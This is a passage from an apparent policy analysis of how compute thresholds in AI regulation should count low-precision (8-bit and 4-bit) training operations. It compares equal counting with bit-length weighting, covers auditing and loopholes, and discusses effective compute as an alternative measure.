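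NVIDIA sells the chips that make 4-bit arithmetic fast, so it gains if developers believe that 4-bit training works. However, it reported the failures and the zero gradients, and it released the models, much of the data and the training recipe. Outsiders can therefore test the finished models, though repeating a run of this size in BF16 would cost far more than most could afford.

### Four bits after pretraining

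A model can be called 4-bit even if its pretraining used no 4-bit operations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, that DeepSeek pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek introduced FP4 only in post-training, when a model learns from example answers and feedback. The software rounds the experts' weights to MXFP4 so that the model adapts to the rounding errors it will have in use. It then converts the rounded weights to FP8 without further loss and multiplies them in FP8. The post-training arithmetic is therefore 8-bit, except in one part of the attention mechanism, which multiplies in FP4. Pretraining was apparently also in FP8, since DeepSeek says the method reuses its "existing FP8 training framework".

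The distinction matters for V4 because its training compute is close to the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The 6ND estimate is 9.7 × 10^24, 3% below the threshold, and the attention operations that 6ND leaves out, or those in post-training, could push the total over. If all the operations counted at half weight, the estimate would be 4.9 × 10^24. DeepSeek uses a kind of weighting when it reports the compute needed to generate a token in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", which is sensible for inference.

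*Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for chips that cannot multiply in 4 bits. The method stores activations and sends them between chips in MXFP4, which saves memory and bandwidth, but does the core multiplications in FP8. Under bit-length weighting, those multiplications should count as 8-bit operations, despite the reference to FP4 training in the title.

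Release names are an equally unreliable guide to training precision, because they give the format of the stored weights. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists base models labelled BF16 and versions labelled NVFP4, which NVIDIA rounded to that format after post-training. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Super's base model in NVFP4 but released it as a BF16 file.

### What the loss gaps are worth

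The formula derived from the scaling laws, w ≈ (1 + Δ/R)^(−4), converts these loss gaps into rough weights. Δ/R is the percentage gap divided by s, the share of the loss that more compute could still remove. Nobody knows s for these models, so the table gives the weight for two values of s. Each weight is relative to the format in the comparison run.

| Run | Operations (6ND) | Comparison | Loss gap | Weight if s = 25% | Weight if s = 10% |
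|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, FP8 | 3.3 × 10^24 | BF16, in two smaller models | Under 0.25% | Above 0.96 | Above 0.91 |
| NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, NVFP4 | 7.2 × 10^23 | FP8, full length | Slightly above 1.5% | About 0.79 | About 0.57 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVFP4 | 6.6 × 10^24 | BF16, three short branches | Under 0.4% | Above 0.94 | Above 0.85 |

For 8-bit training, both values of s give a weight much closer to 1 than to the 0.5 that bit-length weighting assigns. For 4-bit training, the result depends on which run is used. The 12-billion-parameter model has the better comparison, and if only a tenth of its loss was removable, a 4-bit operation was worth 0.57 of an 8-bit one, close to the 0.5 that bit-length weighting implies. Ultra's figures are much more favourable, but they come from branches that each covered 0.4% of the run's tokens and ended before the phase in which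 the gap tends to widen.

The equal benchmark averages of the two 12-billion-parameter models favour a weight near one for low-precision operations. They don't exclude a weight of 0.57, because a 16-bit run with 43% fewer operations might score only about a point lower on such tests, which is within the scatter.

The evidence lacks a run of 10^25 operations or more with a matching BF16 run trained on the same text from start to finish. Agrusa and colleagues trained full-length matching BF16 runs, but stopped at 1 trillion tokens. All the runs in the table are at least 15 times smaller than 10^26 operations, so using their weights at that threshold still requires extrapolation, though much less than using weights from the small experiments.

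### How fast new formats spread

If most developers stayed with BF16, the choice of counting rule would affect few models. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) reports that FP16 and BF16 each gained early users in their first two years, were used in half of new models by around year three, and became the default within five. At that pace, FP8 could be standard by about 2028. Epoch AI expects that 4-bit training may follow, but notes that stability was still a problem.

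The data come from Epoch AI's list of 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025. A program searched the models' technical reports and code for evidence of the number format, and the language model GPT-4.1 judged what it found. This method identified the format for only 272 models. It made eight mistakes on 194 hand-labelled cases, so missing labels are a bigger problem than wrong ones.

Many recent, well-known models are missing because their developers publish little about training. Epoch AI also finds that early users of a new format tend to be large models, often around or above the 90th percentile of training compute for their year. The models closest to the legal thresholds are therefore the most likely to use FP8 early and the least likely to have a known format, so the 2028 estimate may be too late for them. NVIDIA wrote in September 2025 that FP8 training was "now widely adopted",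 four months after Epoch AI had called it emerging.

Outsiders can use 6ND to estimate training compute if all operations count equally. To weight operations by bit length, they would also need the number format, which developers have not disclosed for many of the largest models.

### Chip-hours needed to reach 10^26

As low-precision formats spread, developers need fewer chip-hours to perform a fixed number of operations. Suppose a developer gets 40% of an H100's peak rate. In BF16, one chip then does 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.4 × 10^18 operations per hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. FP8 doubles the peak rate, so the same number of operations takes about 35 million.

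Chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic reduce the chip-hours further. NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 are four and six times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16. Even if they were no faster than an H100 in BF16, 10^26 operations in NVFP4 would take under 18 million chip-hours on the GB200 and under 12 million on the GB300. Both are in fact faster than an H100 in BF16, so these figures are upper bounds. With 16% of the work in BF16, as in NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run, the bounds rise to about 26 and 21 million.

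Real savings are smaller than these figures imply. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, for example, took 2.664 million H800 chip-hours, an average of about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is about 17% of the FP8 peak, assuming that the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has the same peak rates as the H100. (The 6ND count leaves out some of the work, so the true share is somewhat higher.) At DeepSeek's rate, 10^26 operations would take about 81 million chip-hours, more than the 70 million calculated for BF16. FP8 presumably still saved DeepSeek time compared with BF16, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

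A developer with 20,000 H100s and 90 days has 43 million chip-hours. At 40% of peak, that is enough for 0.6 × 10^26 operations in BF16 or 1.2 × 10^26 in FP8. If all operations count equally, switching to FP8 takes the developer over a threshold of 10^26 on the same chips, while under bit-length weighting the count stays at 0.6 × 10^26.

A threshold meant to identify capable models should include the FP8 run, because it is worth at least 1.1 × 10^26 operations in BF16 under the weights estimated from DeepSeek's comparisons. Someone who thinks of a threshold as a limit on spending may see counting low-precision operations equally as a gradual tightening of the rule that no legislature voted for, but the developer's model has also improved.

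A law that also sets a minimum training cost can still exclude a low-precision run that meets its compute threshold. The first version of New York's RAISE Act set that minimum at $100 million. DeepSeek values an H800 chip-hour at $2. If an H100 chip-hour costs the same and the chips run at 40% of their peak speed in each format, a run of just over 10^26 operations costs about $140 million in BF16 and would have met both conditions. The same run in FP8 costs about $70 million and would have fallen outside the law, even though it exceeds the compute threshold when operations count equally at every precision.

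## What each rule rewards and how it could be gamed

A developer near a threshold can choose a number format partly for its effect on the count. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, warns that a count of operations is easy to manipulate when details such as precision are loosely specified. Suppose a developer wants to train the most capable model they can without crossing a threshold of 10^26 operations. Equal counting gives them a small reason to raise precision, though doing so is expensive. Bit-length weighting gives them a stronger reason to lower it, which they would often want to do anyway to save money.

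### Choosing a format to stay below the line

Under equal counting, the developer can perform 10^26 operations in any format, so it can gain from precision only by raising it. The weights derived earlier from Kumar and colleagues' law are 0.83 at 8 bits and 0.99 at 16, so moving from 8 bits to 16 multiplies the run's effective compute by about 1.2. It also doubles the chip time at peak rates. Going beyond 16 bits would probably gain nothing, since Kumar and colleagues treated BF16 as unlimited precision and found no real difference when they used FP32 instead.

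Under bit-length weighting, the developer can perform 16/P × 10^26 operations, which are worth

effective compute = (16/P) × f(P) × 10^26.

At 8 bits this comes to 2 × 0.83 × 10^26, about 1.7 times what the developer gets at 16 bits. The chip time stays the same because there are twice as many operations and each takes half as long. A developer who has already chosen a model and only needs it to count for less can switch to 8 bits, which halves both the count and the chip time.

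These gains are new calculations from the fitted laws, not published results. The table extends them to 4 bits and adds the more favourable multipliers of Panferov and colleagues. Operations and effective compute are in units of 10^26. Chip time assumes a GB200's peak rates and is relative to the 16-bit run.

| Rule | Precision | Operations allowed | Effective compute, Kumar and colleagues | Effective compute, Panferov and colleagues | Chip time |
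|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 16-bit | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Equal counting | 8-bit | 1 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.5 |
| Equal counting | 4-bit | 1 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Bit-length weighting | 16-bit | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Bit-length weighting | 8-bit | 2 | 1.66 | 2.04 | 1 |
| Bit-length weighting | 4-bit | 4 | 0.76 | 2.80 | 1 |

Under bit-length weighting, a developer gains by moving from 16 bits to 4 whenever f(4) is above about a quarter. The developer would lose by switching at Kumar and colleagues' value of 0.19, but would gain by a factor of 2.8 at Panferov and colleagues' 0.70. If a better training recipe raised f(4) to 0.9, the gain would be a factor of about 3.6. Improvements in low-precision training therefore make bit-length weighting easier to exploit, even if the law stays the same. They also make equal counting more accurate, because a 4-bit operation comes closer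 to being worth a 16-bit one.

Equal counting distorts the choice of number format at 4 bits. Moving from 4 bits to 16 would raise effective compute 1.4 times on one set of multipliers and about five times on the other, so a developer just below the threshold might give up 4-bit arithmetic and pay for four times the chip time. But the most the developer can get this way is a 16-bit run of 10^26 operations, which is presumably what drafters had in mind in 2023. Under weighting, a developer who games the rule gets a better model than any 16-bit run below the threshold could produce.

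Lowering the threshold would cancel the gain from low precision only if everyone trained in the same format. If everyone used 8 bits, a weighted threshold of 0.5 × 10^26 would cover exactly the same models as an unweighted threshold of 10^26. But developers use several formats at once. The lower threshold would also cover 16-bit runs of just over 0.5 × 10^26 operations, while a 4-bit run could use almost 2 × 10^26 and stay below it. Moving the threshold makes the rule stricter or looser for everyone, but it doesn't change how much an operation in one format counts relative to an operation in another.

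### How to measure the width of an operation

Weighting operations by bit length requires defining an operation's width, and plausible definitions give very different counts. A run that multiplies 4-bit numbers and adds the products in 32 bits could count as a 4-bit run, a 32-bit run or something in between.

For example, a rule could weight the multiplication and the addition separately, each by its own width. A 4-bit multiplication and a 32-bit addition total 36 bits. The equivalent pair in a BF16 run totals 16 + 32 = 48, so the 4-bit run would count for 75% as much as the BF16 run instead of 25%. If the rule used the widest number involved, both runs would count as 32-bit and the discount would disappear.

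| How the rule measures width | Weight of a 4-bit operation (16-bit = 1) | 4-bit operations that count as one 16-bit operation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the multiplication | 0.25 | 4 |
| Inputs and shared scales, MXFP4 | 0.27 | 3.8 |
| Inputs and shared scales, NVFP4 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Multiplication and addition, each at its own width | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| Widest number involved, including the sum | 1 | 1 |
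| Inputs to the multiplication, squared | 0.06 | 16 |

The US export rule for chips uses only the width of the wider input to the multiplication. This is the easiest convention to apply, because developers know the format of their inputs but may not know how a chip keeps its running sum. DeepSeek found, for instance, that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of the sum during 8-bit multiplication. If the count also depended on the width of the sum, a developer using that chip would get a lower count because its addition is less accurate.

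Even for chips, officials needed more than one attempt at a weighted measure. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the October 2023 rule replaced an earlier measure, bits × TOPS (trillions of operations per second), with total processing performance and revised the technical notes. The earlier rule was only a year old. A chip's formats and peak speeds are fixed, and officials can read them off a datasheet, whereas a developer can mix formats freely in a training run.

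Shared scales make less difference. Counting them turns MXFP4 into a 4.25-bit format and NVFP4 into a 4.5-bit one, so a developer at the threshold would lose about 6% of their allowed operations with MXFP4 and 11% with NVFP4. Whether scales count would matter more if blocks became smaller. With an 8-bit scale for every four numbers, a "4-bit" format would store six bits per number, and a rule that ignored scales would let developers regain accuracy without increasing their count. Scales also add some arithmetic that the 6ND formula leaves out. After summing the products in a block of 16, a chip has to multiply the result by two scales, which means two extra multiplications for every 32 operations.

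Whoever writes the rule must also choose how fast the weight falls with bit width. According to IBM Research's *How low-precision computing boosts efficiency*, energy use and silicon area grow with the square of the number of bits, so halving the bits cuts both to a quarter. On that basis, an 8-bit operation would count as 1/4 and a 4-bit operation as 1/16. The developer's gain from switching from 16 bits to 8 would rise from 1.7 to 3.3 times. The gain from switching to 4 bits would be about threefold even with Kumar and colleagues' f(4) of 0.19, and about elevenfold with Panferov and colleagues' 0.70.

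Measured savings from lower precision are smaller than either formula implies. IBM Research puts the speed-up from FP8 training at up to 50%. If that means 1.5 times the speed of 16-bit training, a weight based on chip time would be at least 0.67 at 8 bits. The saving also depends on the chip. IBM Research points out that hardware built for higher precision still uses its large multipliers to process narrow numbers, so it uses the same area and power. A weight based on resource use would therefore have to vary from chip to chip, and it would not measure how much the operation contributed to the model.

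Developers often round only the weights during training. Kumar and colleagues explain that this saves no training compute, because the chip still multiplies at high precision. IBM Research lists 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations as one of the two main approaches to low precision, alongside using 8 bits for both. If the count depended on the width of the weights, a run with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations would get the full 4-bit discount for 16-bit multiplications. The chip rule avoids this by using the width of the wider input.

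Simulated low precision, which Kumar and colleagues used in their experiments, raises the same issue less obviously. Both inputs to a multiplication hold values that would fit in a few bits, but the chip handles them in a wider format. A weighting rule therefore has to refer to the format the chip multiplies in, rather than to how many distinct values the numbers can take.

These questions all have workable answers, but a legislator would have to settle each one, and the table above shows that the answers can change the count for the same run by a factor of 16. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in such counts could create loopholes. Equal counting avoids most of the questions about width, but it is still hard to define what counts as an operation.

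### Integers, lookups and emulated arithmetic

Wording that covers only floating-point operations leaves the largest loophole. Hooker argued in 2024 that the EU AI Act could fail to cover models trained with integer arithmetic. The Commission's later guidelines make that reading less likely without ruling it out. If integer operations didn't count at all, a run of 10^26 operations with 95% of them in integers would count as 5 × 10^24, half the EU's threshold. That is a twentyfold cut, while the largest discount in the table above, the squared weight for a 4-bit run, is sixteenfold.

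Some chips can already do AI arithmetic in integers. IBM Research's Spyre chip, for example, multiplies and accumulates in INT8 and INT4 as well as in FP16 and FP8. But none of the large runs with published details used integers for most of their training, so leaving integer operations out of the definition is so far more a weakness in the text than a known way to game the rule. Wording as broad as the Frontier Model Forum's would easily fix it. A weighted rule would need the same fix, because a weight has no effect on operations the definition leaves out.

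Operations are harder to count in networks that avoid multiplication. IBM Research describes work on weights that can be only −1, 0 or 1. Multiplying by such a weight means keeping a number, dropping it or changing its sign, so the chip needs only additions and subtractions. A literal count would therefore include one operation where an ordinary network has two, a multiplication and an addition.

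The saving in a whole training run would be smaller. The forward pass and the step that carries the error backwards both use the weights, but the step that computes the corrections multiplies activations by gradients, which are ordinary numbers. If the first two fell from 2N operations per token to N each, the total would be 4N instead of 6N, a third less. Skipping the zero weights would reduce the total further. IBM Research says this work is at an early stage, but Kumar and colleagues cite models that other researchers have trained with such weights at scale, and explain that weights tolerate this much rounding because they are less sensitive than activations.

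A chip could also replace multiplication with a table of stored answers. The table would be small, because two 4-bit numbers can form only 16 × 16 = 256 pairs. Looking up an answer isn't usually considered arithmetic, though the EU oddly counts "assignments", which might include lookups. The chip would still add the products, so a literal count would fall by about half. But the table holds the same products that multiplication would give, so the trained model would be identical and a count that tracks capability should not change.

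Emulation, which builds a high-precision multiplication out of several low-precision ones, has the opposite effect. For example, a chip can split each 16-bit integer into two 8-bit halves and get the product from four smaller multiplications, much as a person multiplies 23 by 45 by adding 20 × 40, 20 × 5, 3 × 40 and 3 × 5. If the rule counts every step the chip performs, each multiply-accumulate then counts as four, even though the model hasn't changed.

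A chip can emulate one 16-bit multiplication with four 8-bit ones, which count as four operations under equal counting, two under linear weighting by bit length and one under quadratic weighting. If the chip splits the numbers into 4-bit pieces, it needs 16 multiplications, which count as 16, 4 and 1 under the same rules. Correcting this overcount is the best argument for a quadratic weight, but few training runs would need the correction. NVIDIA's chips perform 8-bit operations only twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so emulation, which needs four of them, would be slower than using the 16-bit hardware directly. A developer also has no reason to use emulation to avoid a threshold, since it raises the unweighted count.

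Equal counting can handle ternary weights, lookups and emulation in the same way, by counting the operations in the model's mathematics rather than the steps a particular chip takes. A weight of −1 still multiplies an input, and an emulated multiplication is still one multiplication. For a dense language model, 6ND already gives this count. The Frontier Model Forum excludes recomputed intermediate results because the extra operations save memory without making the model more capable, and the same reasoning applies to the extra steps of emulation.

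Counting the mathematical operations still leaves some ambiguity. Hooker notes that theoretical counts fall when developers use sparsity (setting some weights to zero) or dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), although the resulting models can be as good as dense ones or better. A rule has to specify whether a multiplication by zero counts. An entirely new kind of network might have no standard formula for the count. Bit-length weighting has the same problems because it adjusts the same count for precision.

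### The case for discounting cheap operations

The best argument for a discount is that equal counting can be unfair to developers who use efficient, low-precision arithmetic. Lower precision makes each operation cheaper, so a developer with a smaller budget can reach a legal threshold. At peak rates, 10^26 operations on H100 chips cost half as much in FP8 as in BF16. If legislators chose 10^26 because only the richest companies could afford it, they may not have intended the rule to cover a company with half that budget.

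Equal counting can also seem to penalise efficient use of hardware. A developer who uses low-precision hardware reaches the threshold with fewer chips and less electricity than one who stays with 16 bits. Equal counting therefore gives some developers near the threshold a reason to use the less efficient format. A weighted count would rise with the resources used, which many people would consider a fairer basis for a legal burden.

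Switching a training run to a lower-precision format does not change its 6ND count. The developer pays less for the run, and the law treats the model as before. The count rises only if the developer uses the savings to train a larger model or train on more text, which produces a more capable model.

Faster chips have the same effect. If a new chip performed 16-bit operations at half the price, developers with smaller budgets would reach the threshold sooner, but the usual proposals don't discount operations on newer chips. Hooker is sceptical of compute thresholds but likes that operation counts don't change with the hardware. A legislature that wants to exempt low-budget developers can set a minimum training cost, as the first version of New York's RAISE Act did, without making the measure of compute less accurate.

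Hooker makes a different argument for treating precision separately. She writes that counting integer and floating-point operations equally "makes no sense", because low precision usually does significant harm to performance, so a quantized model won't carry the same risk. This is a better reason for a discount than cost, since it concerns capability, but she doesn't estimate how large the harm is. Later evidence shows little harm at 8 bits, where halving the count would be a much larger error than leaving it alone. Her objection has more force at 4 bits, because some estimates value a 4-bit operation at well below one higher-precision operation. Even then, the discount should match the measured harm, for which the number of bits is a poor guide.

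The objection also applies to many models that a weighted training count would not affect. Developers often train a model in 16 bits and then round the finished weights to 4 bits. The training operations were all 16-bit, so they count in full under either rule, even if rounding makes the model worse.

### What an auditor would have to check

Under equal counting, an auditor needs two main numbers, the model's parameter count (N) and the number of training tokens (D). N follows from the model's design, though for a mixture-of-experts model the auditor also has to confirm how many parameters each token uses. D is harder to verify because it depends on the developer's records of each stage of training. The auditor can then calculate the operation count without knowing which number formats the developer used.

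Bit-length weighting requires the same two numbers and a breakdown of the operations by format. In a run like NVIDIA's, the auditor would have to establish which layers used NVFP4 and which used BF16, whether the forward and backward passes differed, and when the developer switched formats. The auditor can't determine this from the finished model, as the BF16 release of Nemotron 3 Super's base model shows. They would have to examine the training code and its settings for every stage, or rerun a short part of the training from a saved checkpoint and observe which operations the chips perform.

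A developer could also lower its weighted count by misreporting precision. Describing an 8-bit run as a 4-bit one would halve the count, even with N and D reported correctly. Under equal counting, the same false statement would not change a count based on 6ND.

Weighting does have one advantage for an auditor who sees only the hardware, such as a cloud provider. Because chips have usually doubled their speed with each halving of the width, the weighted count is roughly

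C_weighted ≈ chip time × 16-bit peak rate × fraction of peak achieved.

Under weighting, an auditor can estimate the count from chip time without knowing the number format. In the earlier example of 20,000 H100s running for 90 days, the weighted count is the same in BF16 and FP8. An auditor applying equal counting to the same chip time would have to know the format or accept a twofold uncertainty. Each rule therefore has one method that doesn't require the format, chip time for weighting and 6ND for equal counting.

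The chip-time method is the less accurate of the two. On a GB300, where 4-bit arithmetic is six times as fast as 16-bit rather than four times, it would understate the weighted count of a 4-bit run by a third. The fraction of peak speed that chips achieve also varies a lot. DeepSeek-V3's training averaged about 17% of the FP8 peak, so an auditor who assumed 40% would have overestimated the count more than twofold. With that much variation, an auditor could mistake a false claim about precision for poor use of the chips. The Frontier Model Forum calls the formula method more precise and often preferable, and suggests that companies might use the chip-time method for a first assessment.

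Auditors could apply either rule more easily if every company kept its records in the same way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that compute use is hard to audit because it lacks a shared standard like those in financial accounting, which let outsiders compare one organisation's books with another's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* similarly says that counting operations still involves technical ambiguities and that thresholds need more precise definitions.

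Casper and colleagues want accounting standards that companies and jurisdictions can implement consistently. Under bit-length weighting, governments would have to agree on how to treat running sums, shared scales and mixed inputs, or the same NVFP4 run could exceed the threshold in one country but not in another. They would also have to revise those definitions as chip makers introduced new formats. Under equal counting, a new format would need no new weight, and the auditor would still start with the number of parameters and tokens.

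## Effective compute as an alternative to counting operations

Effective compute is the amount of compute that a fixed reference method would need to match the finished model's performance. A regulator who used it would have to choose a reference method and a performance test instead of deciding how much a 4-bit operation should count. Those choices can change the result far more than precision does.

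### How to estimate effective compute

Whoever makes the estimate first specifies the reference method: an architecture, a training text, a number format such as BF16, and an optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights). They use this method to train a series of small models with increasing amounts of compute, and measure each model's loss on the same unseen text. They then fit a curve to these losses and extend it to find the amount of compute at which it reaches the new model's loss.

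If the removable loss R falls as C^(−1/4), as it roughly does with Kumar and colleagues' constants, the last step is

C_effective = C₀ × (R₀/R)^4,

where R₀ is the removable loss of the reference method with C₀ operations. Suppose the curve gives R₀ = 0.10 at 10^26 operations and the new model has R = 0.09. Its effective compute is then 10^26 × (0.10/0.09)^4, or about 1.5 × 10^26.

R₀ is an extrapolation, because nobody is likely to train an outdated model with 10^26 operations just to check the curve. If its true value is 0.11, the new model's effective compute is 2.2 × 10^26. An error of 0.01 in the predicted loss therefore changes the answer by 46%. Counting all operations equally overstates a 4-bit run by about the same amount, if Panferov and colleagues' multiplier is right.

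The estimator could also use a benchmark score instead of loss. Heim and Koessler compare the two. Loss changes smoothly with compute and is easier to measure, but it is a poor indicator of what a model can do in the world, so effective compute based on loss tracks risk no better than training compute does. Benchmark scores are closer to real abilities, but they can jump as models grow. They also stop being useful near full marks, where models with very different amounts of training can score the same.

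### One factor among several

Suppose a developer trains a model in 4 bits with 5 × 10^25 operations, and the reference method is 16-bit training as practised in 2023. The factors below are invented for illustration, except the last, which is Panferov and colleagues' multiplier for 4 bits.

| Change from the reference method | Factor | Effective compute so far |
|---|---|---|
| None (operations performed) | – | 0.50 × 10^26 |
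| Better-filtered training text | 2.0 | 1.00 × 10^26 |
| More efficient architecture | 1.5 | 1.50 × 10^26 |
| Better optimiser | 1.2 | 1.80 × 10^26 |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit training | 0.70 | 1.26 × 10^26 |

This run reaches half of a 10^26 threshold under equal counting and an eighth under bit-length weighting, but its effective compute exceeds the threshold. If the better text multiplied effective compute by 3 instead of 2, the total would rise by 50%, slightly more than it would if the developer had trained in 16 bits.

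Multiplying the factors assumes that they don't affect one another, which may be false. For example, an optimiser that helps a lot at 16-bit precision might help less at 4-bit precision. Measuring the finished model avoids this assumption but doesn't show which change produced the gain.

A regulator who applied a precision discount to effective compute would count precision twice. The factor of 0.70 has already reduced the effective compute of the model in the table to 1.26 × 10^26, and a further weight of 4/16 would reduce it to about 0.3 × 10^26. The regulator could also double count, less obviously, by adjusting raw counts with a general estimate of how fast training methods improve. If some of the models behind that estimate were trained in 8 or 4 bits, any harm from rounding has already lowered the estimate. An estimate based on cost rather than operations is unsuitable for adjusting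 a count of operations, because cheaper 8-bit arithmetic would appear in it as an improvement in method.

### How much raw counts miss

The case for effective compute depends on how poorly raw operation counts track capability and risk. Hooker thinks they track both very poorly, because the number of operations doesn't indicate how well the resulting model performs. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best average score for a model of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She also points out that Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion.

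But comparisons by parameter count exaggerate the problem, because small models now train on far more text. An 8-billion-parameter model with 2,000 training tokens per parameter takes as many operations to train as an 80-billion-parameter model with 20. Some of the progress Hooker describes therefore came from operations that a threshold counts. Better data and later stages of training probably explain much of the rest.

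Hooker also gives the example of two models with the same training compute, only one of which has had safety training. A threshold treats them alike although one is less dangerous. Effective compute wouldn't solve this, since safety training changes a model's behavior more than its capabilities.

In a 2025 article written with staff of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that newer training methods are weakening the link further. Its main example is reasoning training, a form of post-training in which a model learns to work through problems at length. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, and 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed almost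 nothing.

That comparison is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and o1 also uses more compute on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. In NVIDIA's comparison of 4-bit and 8-bit pretraining, no test score differed by more than four points.

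Reasoning training was also growing quickly. Epoch AI put the growth at tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. Starting from a tenth of pretraining compute, it would catch up in about five months at that pace. (The growth has to slow after that, since reasoning training can then grow only about as fast as the developer's whole budget.)

Other methods use compute that a count may leave out. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. If a regulator also counts the teacher's training, the total rises from 3% of the teacher's compute to 103%, a 34-fold increase. By comparison, the choice between equal counting and bit-length weighting changes the count for a 4-bit run at most fourfold.

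Developers also use models to write training text. Generating this text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, which Epoch AI calls an unusually high share. The EU includes such compute in its total, but the 2023 executive order did not. Reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, also take compute to train and run, and Epoch AI says current rules ignore it. Search tools and coding environments can improve a model after training without adding to the count.

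| Source of error in a raw count | Reported size | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit training | An operation is worth 0.83 to 1.02 of a 16-bit one | Little or no overstatement |
| 4-bit training | An operation is worth 0.19 to 0.70 of a 16-bit one in small experiments | Overstates the model |
| Post-training enhancements | Equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute | Understates the model |
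| Distillation (DistilBERT) | 97% of the performance for 3% of the compute | Understates the model |
| Synthetic data (phi-4) | About 25% of pretraining compute | Understates the model if left out |

The range of 5 to 20 comes from earlier research cited by Hooker and by Heim and Koessler. It is based on performance at particular tasks, while the precision figures are based on loss, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the effects of 8-bit training are tiny compared with those of post-training and distillation, and they go in the opposite direction. Counting all operations equally makes a low-precision model look somewhat more capable than it is, while leaving out the gains from post-training and distillation makes a model look less capable than it is. Weighting operations by bit length would usually make this understatement worse.

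### How companies have used effective compute

Heim and Koessler think effective compute is currently best used inside companies, which have the records and tools to measure it. They say companies can use it in their safety frameworks to decide which versions of a model to test, and cite early frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

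An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had two levels of testing, preliminary and comprehensive. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed, or effective compute had grown more than fourfold, since the last comprehensive assessment, and do a new one if so. The post objects that "routinely" sets no deadline for the check, and suggests that Anthropic commit to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

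A trigger like this avoids some of the problems of a legal threshold. The company needs only the ratio between two of its own models, so some errors in the reference curve cancel out. The six-month limit also covers improvements that the measure doesn't capture. Precision would make a modest difference. If a company moved from 16 bits to 8 while performing four times as many operations, effective compute would grow 3.3-fold using Kumar and colleagues' multiplier, just short of the trigger.

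Both companies have since reorganised their frameworks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, centres on risk reports and has sections on their timing and external review. The two levels of capability assessment are no longer among its main headings. Anthropic replaced version 3.3 after only six weeks, which is faster than a legislature could rewrite a trigger.

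OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is organised around three areas of dangerous capability, one of them biological and chemical. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models covered by the EU's AI Act. That framework depends on legal compute thresholds, and OpenAI notes in it that the *Preparedness Framework* does not. OpenAI therefore uses the legal count where the law requires it and its own definitions of risk elsewhere.

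### The exclusion in export entry 4E091

The closest a US regulator came to writing effective compute into a rule was an exclusion in 4E091, the control on model weights that exporters never had to apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) saw no point in restricting a closed model weaker than the best open model, because anyone who wanted a model for harmful purposes could download the open one and would have no reason to steal the closed one.

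To apply this idea, officials would have used a combination of common benchmarks to identify the most advanced published model. They would then have estimated how many operations the most efficient published training methods would need to match it. A closed model trained with fewer operations than this estimate would not have needed a licence. The estimate amounts to that published model's effective compute, with the best published methods as the reference. A developer could have classified its own model using BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or asked BIS to decide.

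BIS added that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", to give exporters certainty. Suppose the number was 3 × 10^26 and a company had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, so it could export the weights freely. Without this rule, if researchers published a method that halved the compute needed, the number would fall to 1.5 × 10^26. The company would then need a licence, even though its model had not changed and the stronger open model was still available to everyone. Under the rule, the number could only rise, when someone published a better model.

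In exchange for that certainty, the exclusion would have grown less accurate, because it compares operations rather than capabilities. BIS observed that closed developers had secret methods that got more out of the same compute. If those methods were twice as efficient as the published ones, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be as good as one trained with 4 × 10^26 using published methods. It would be better than the best open model and still escape the control. As methods improved and the number stayed the same, more models could escape this way.

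Low precision could cause the opposite error. The method that uses the fewest operations would probably use 16 bits, because narrow formats save time rather than operations. With a multiplier of 0.70, a 4-bit run of 3.5 × 10^26 operations has an effective compute of about 2.5 × 10^26. The resulting model would be weaker than the open model, but it would need a licence because its raw count is above 3 × 10^26.

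The exclusion probably had no practical effect in January 2025, because BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the level at which the control began.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

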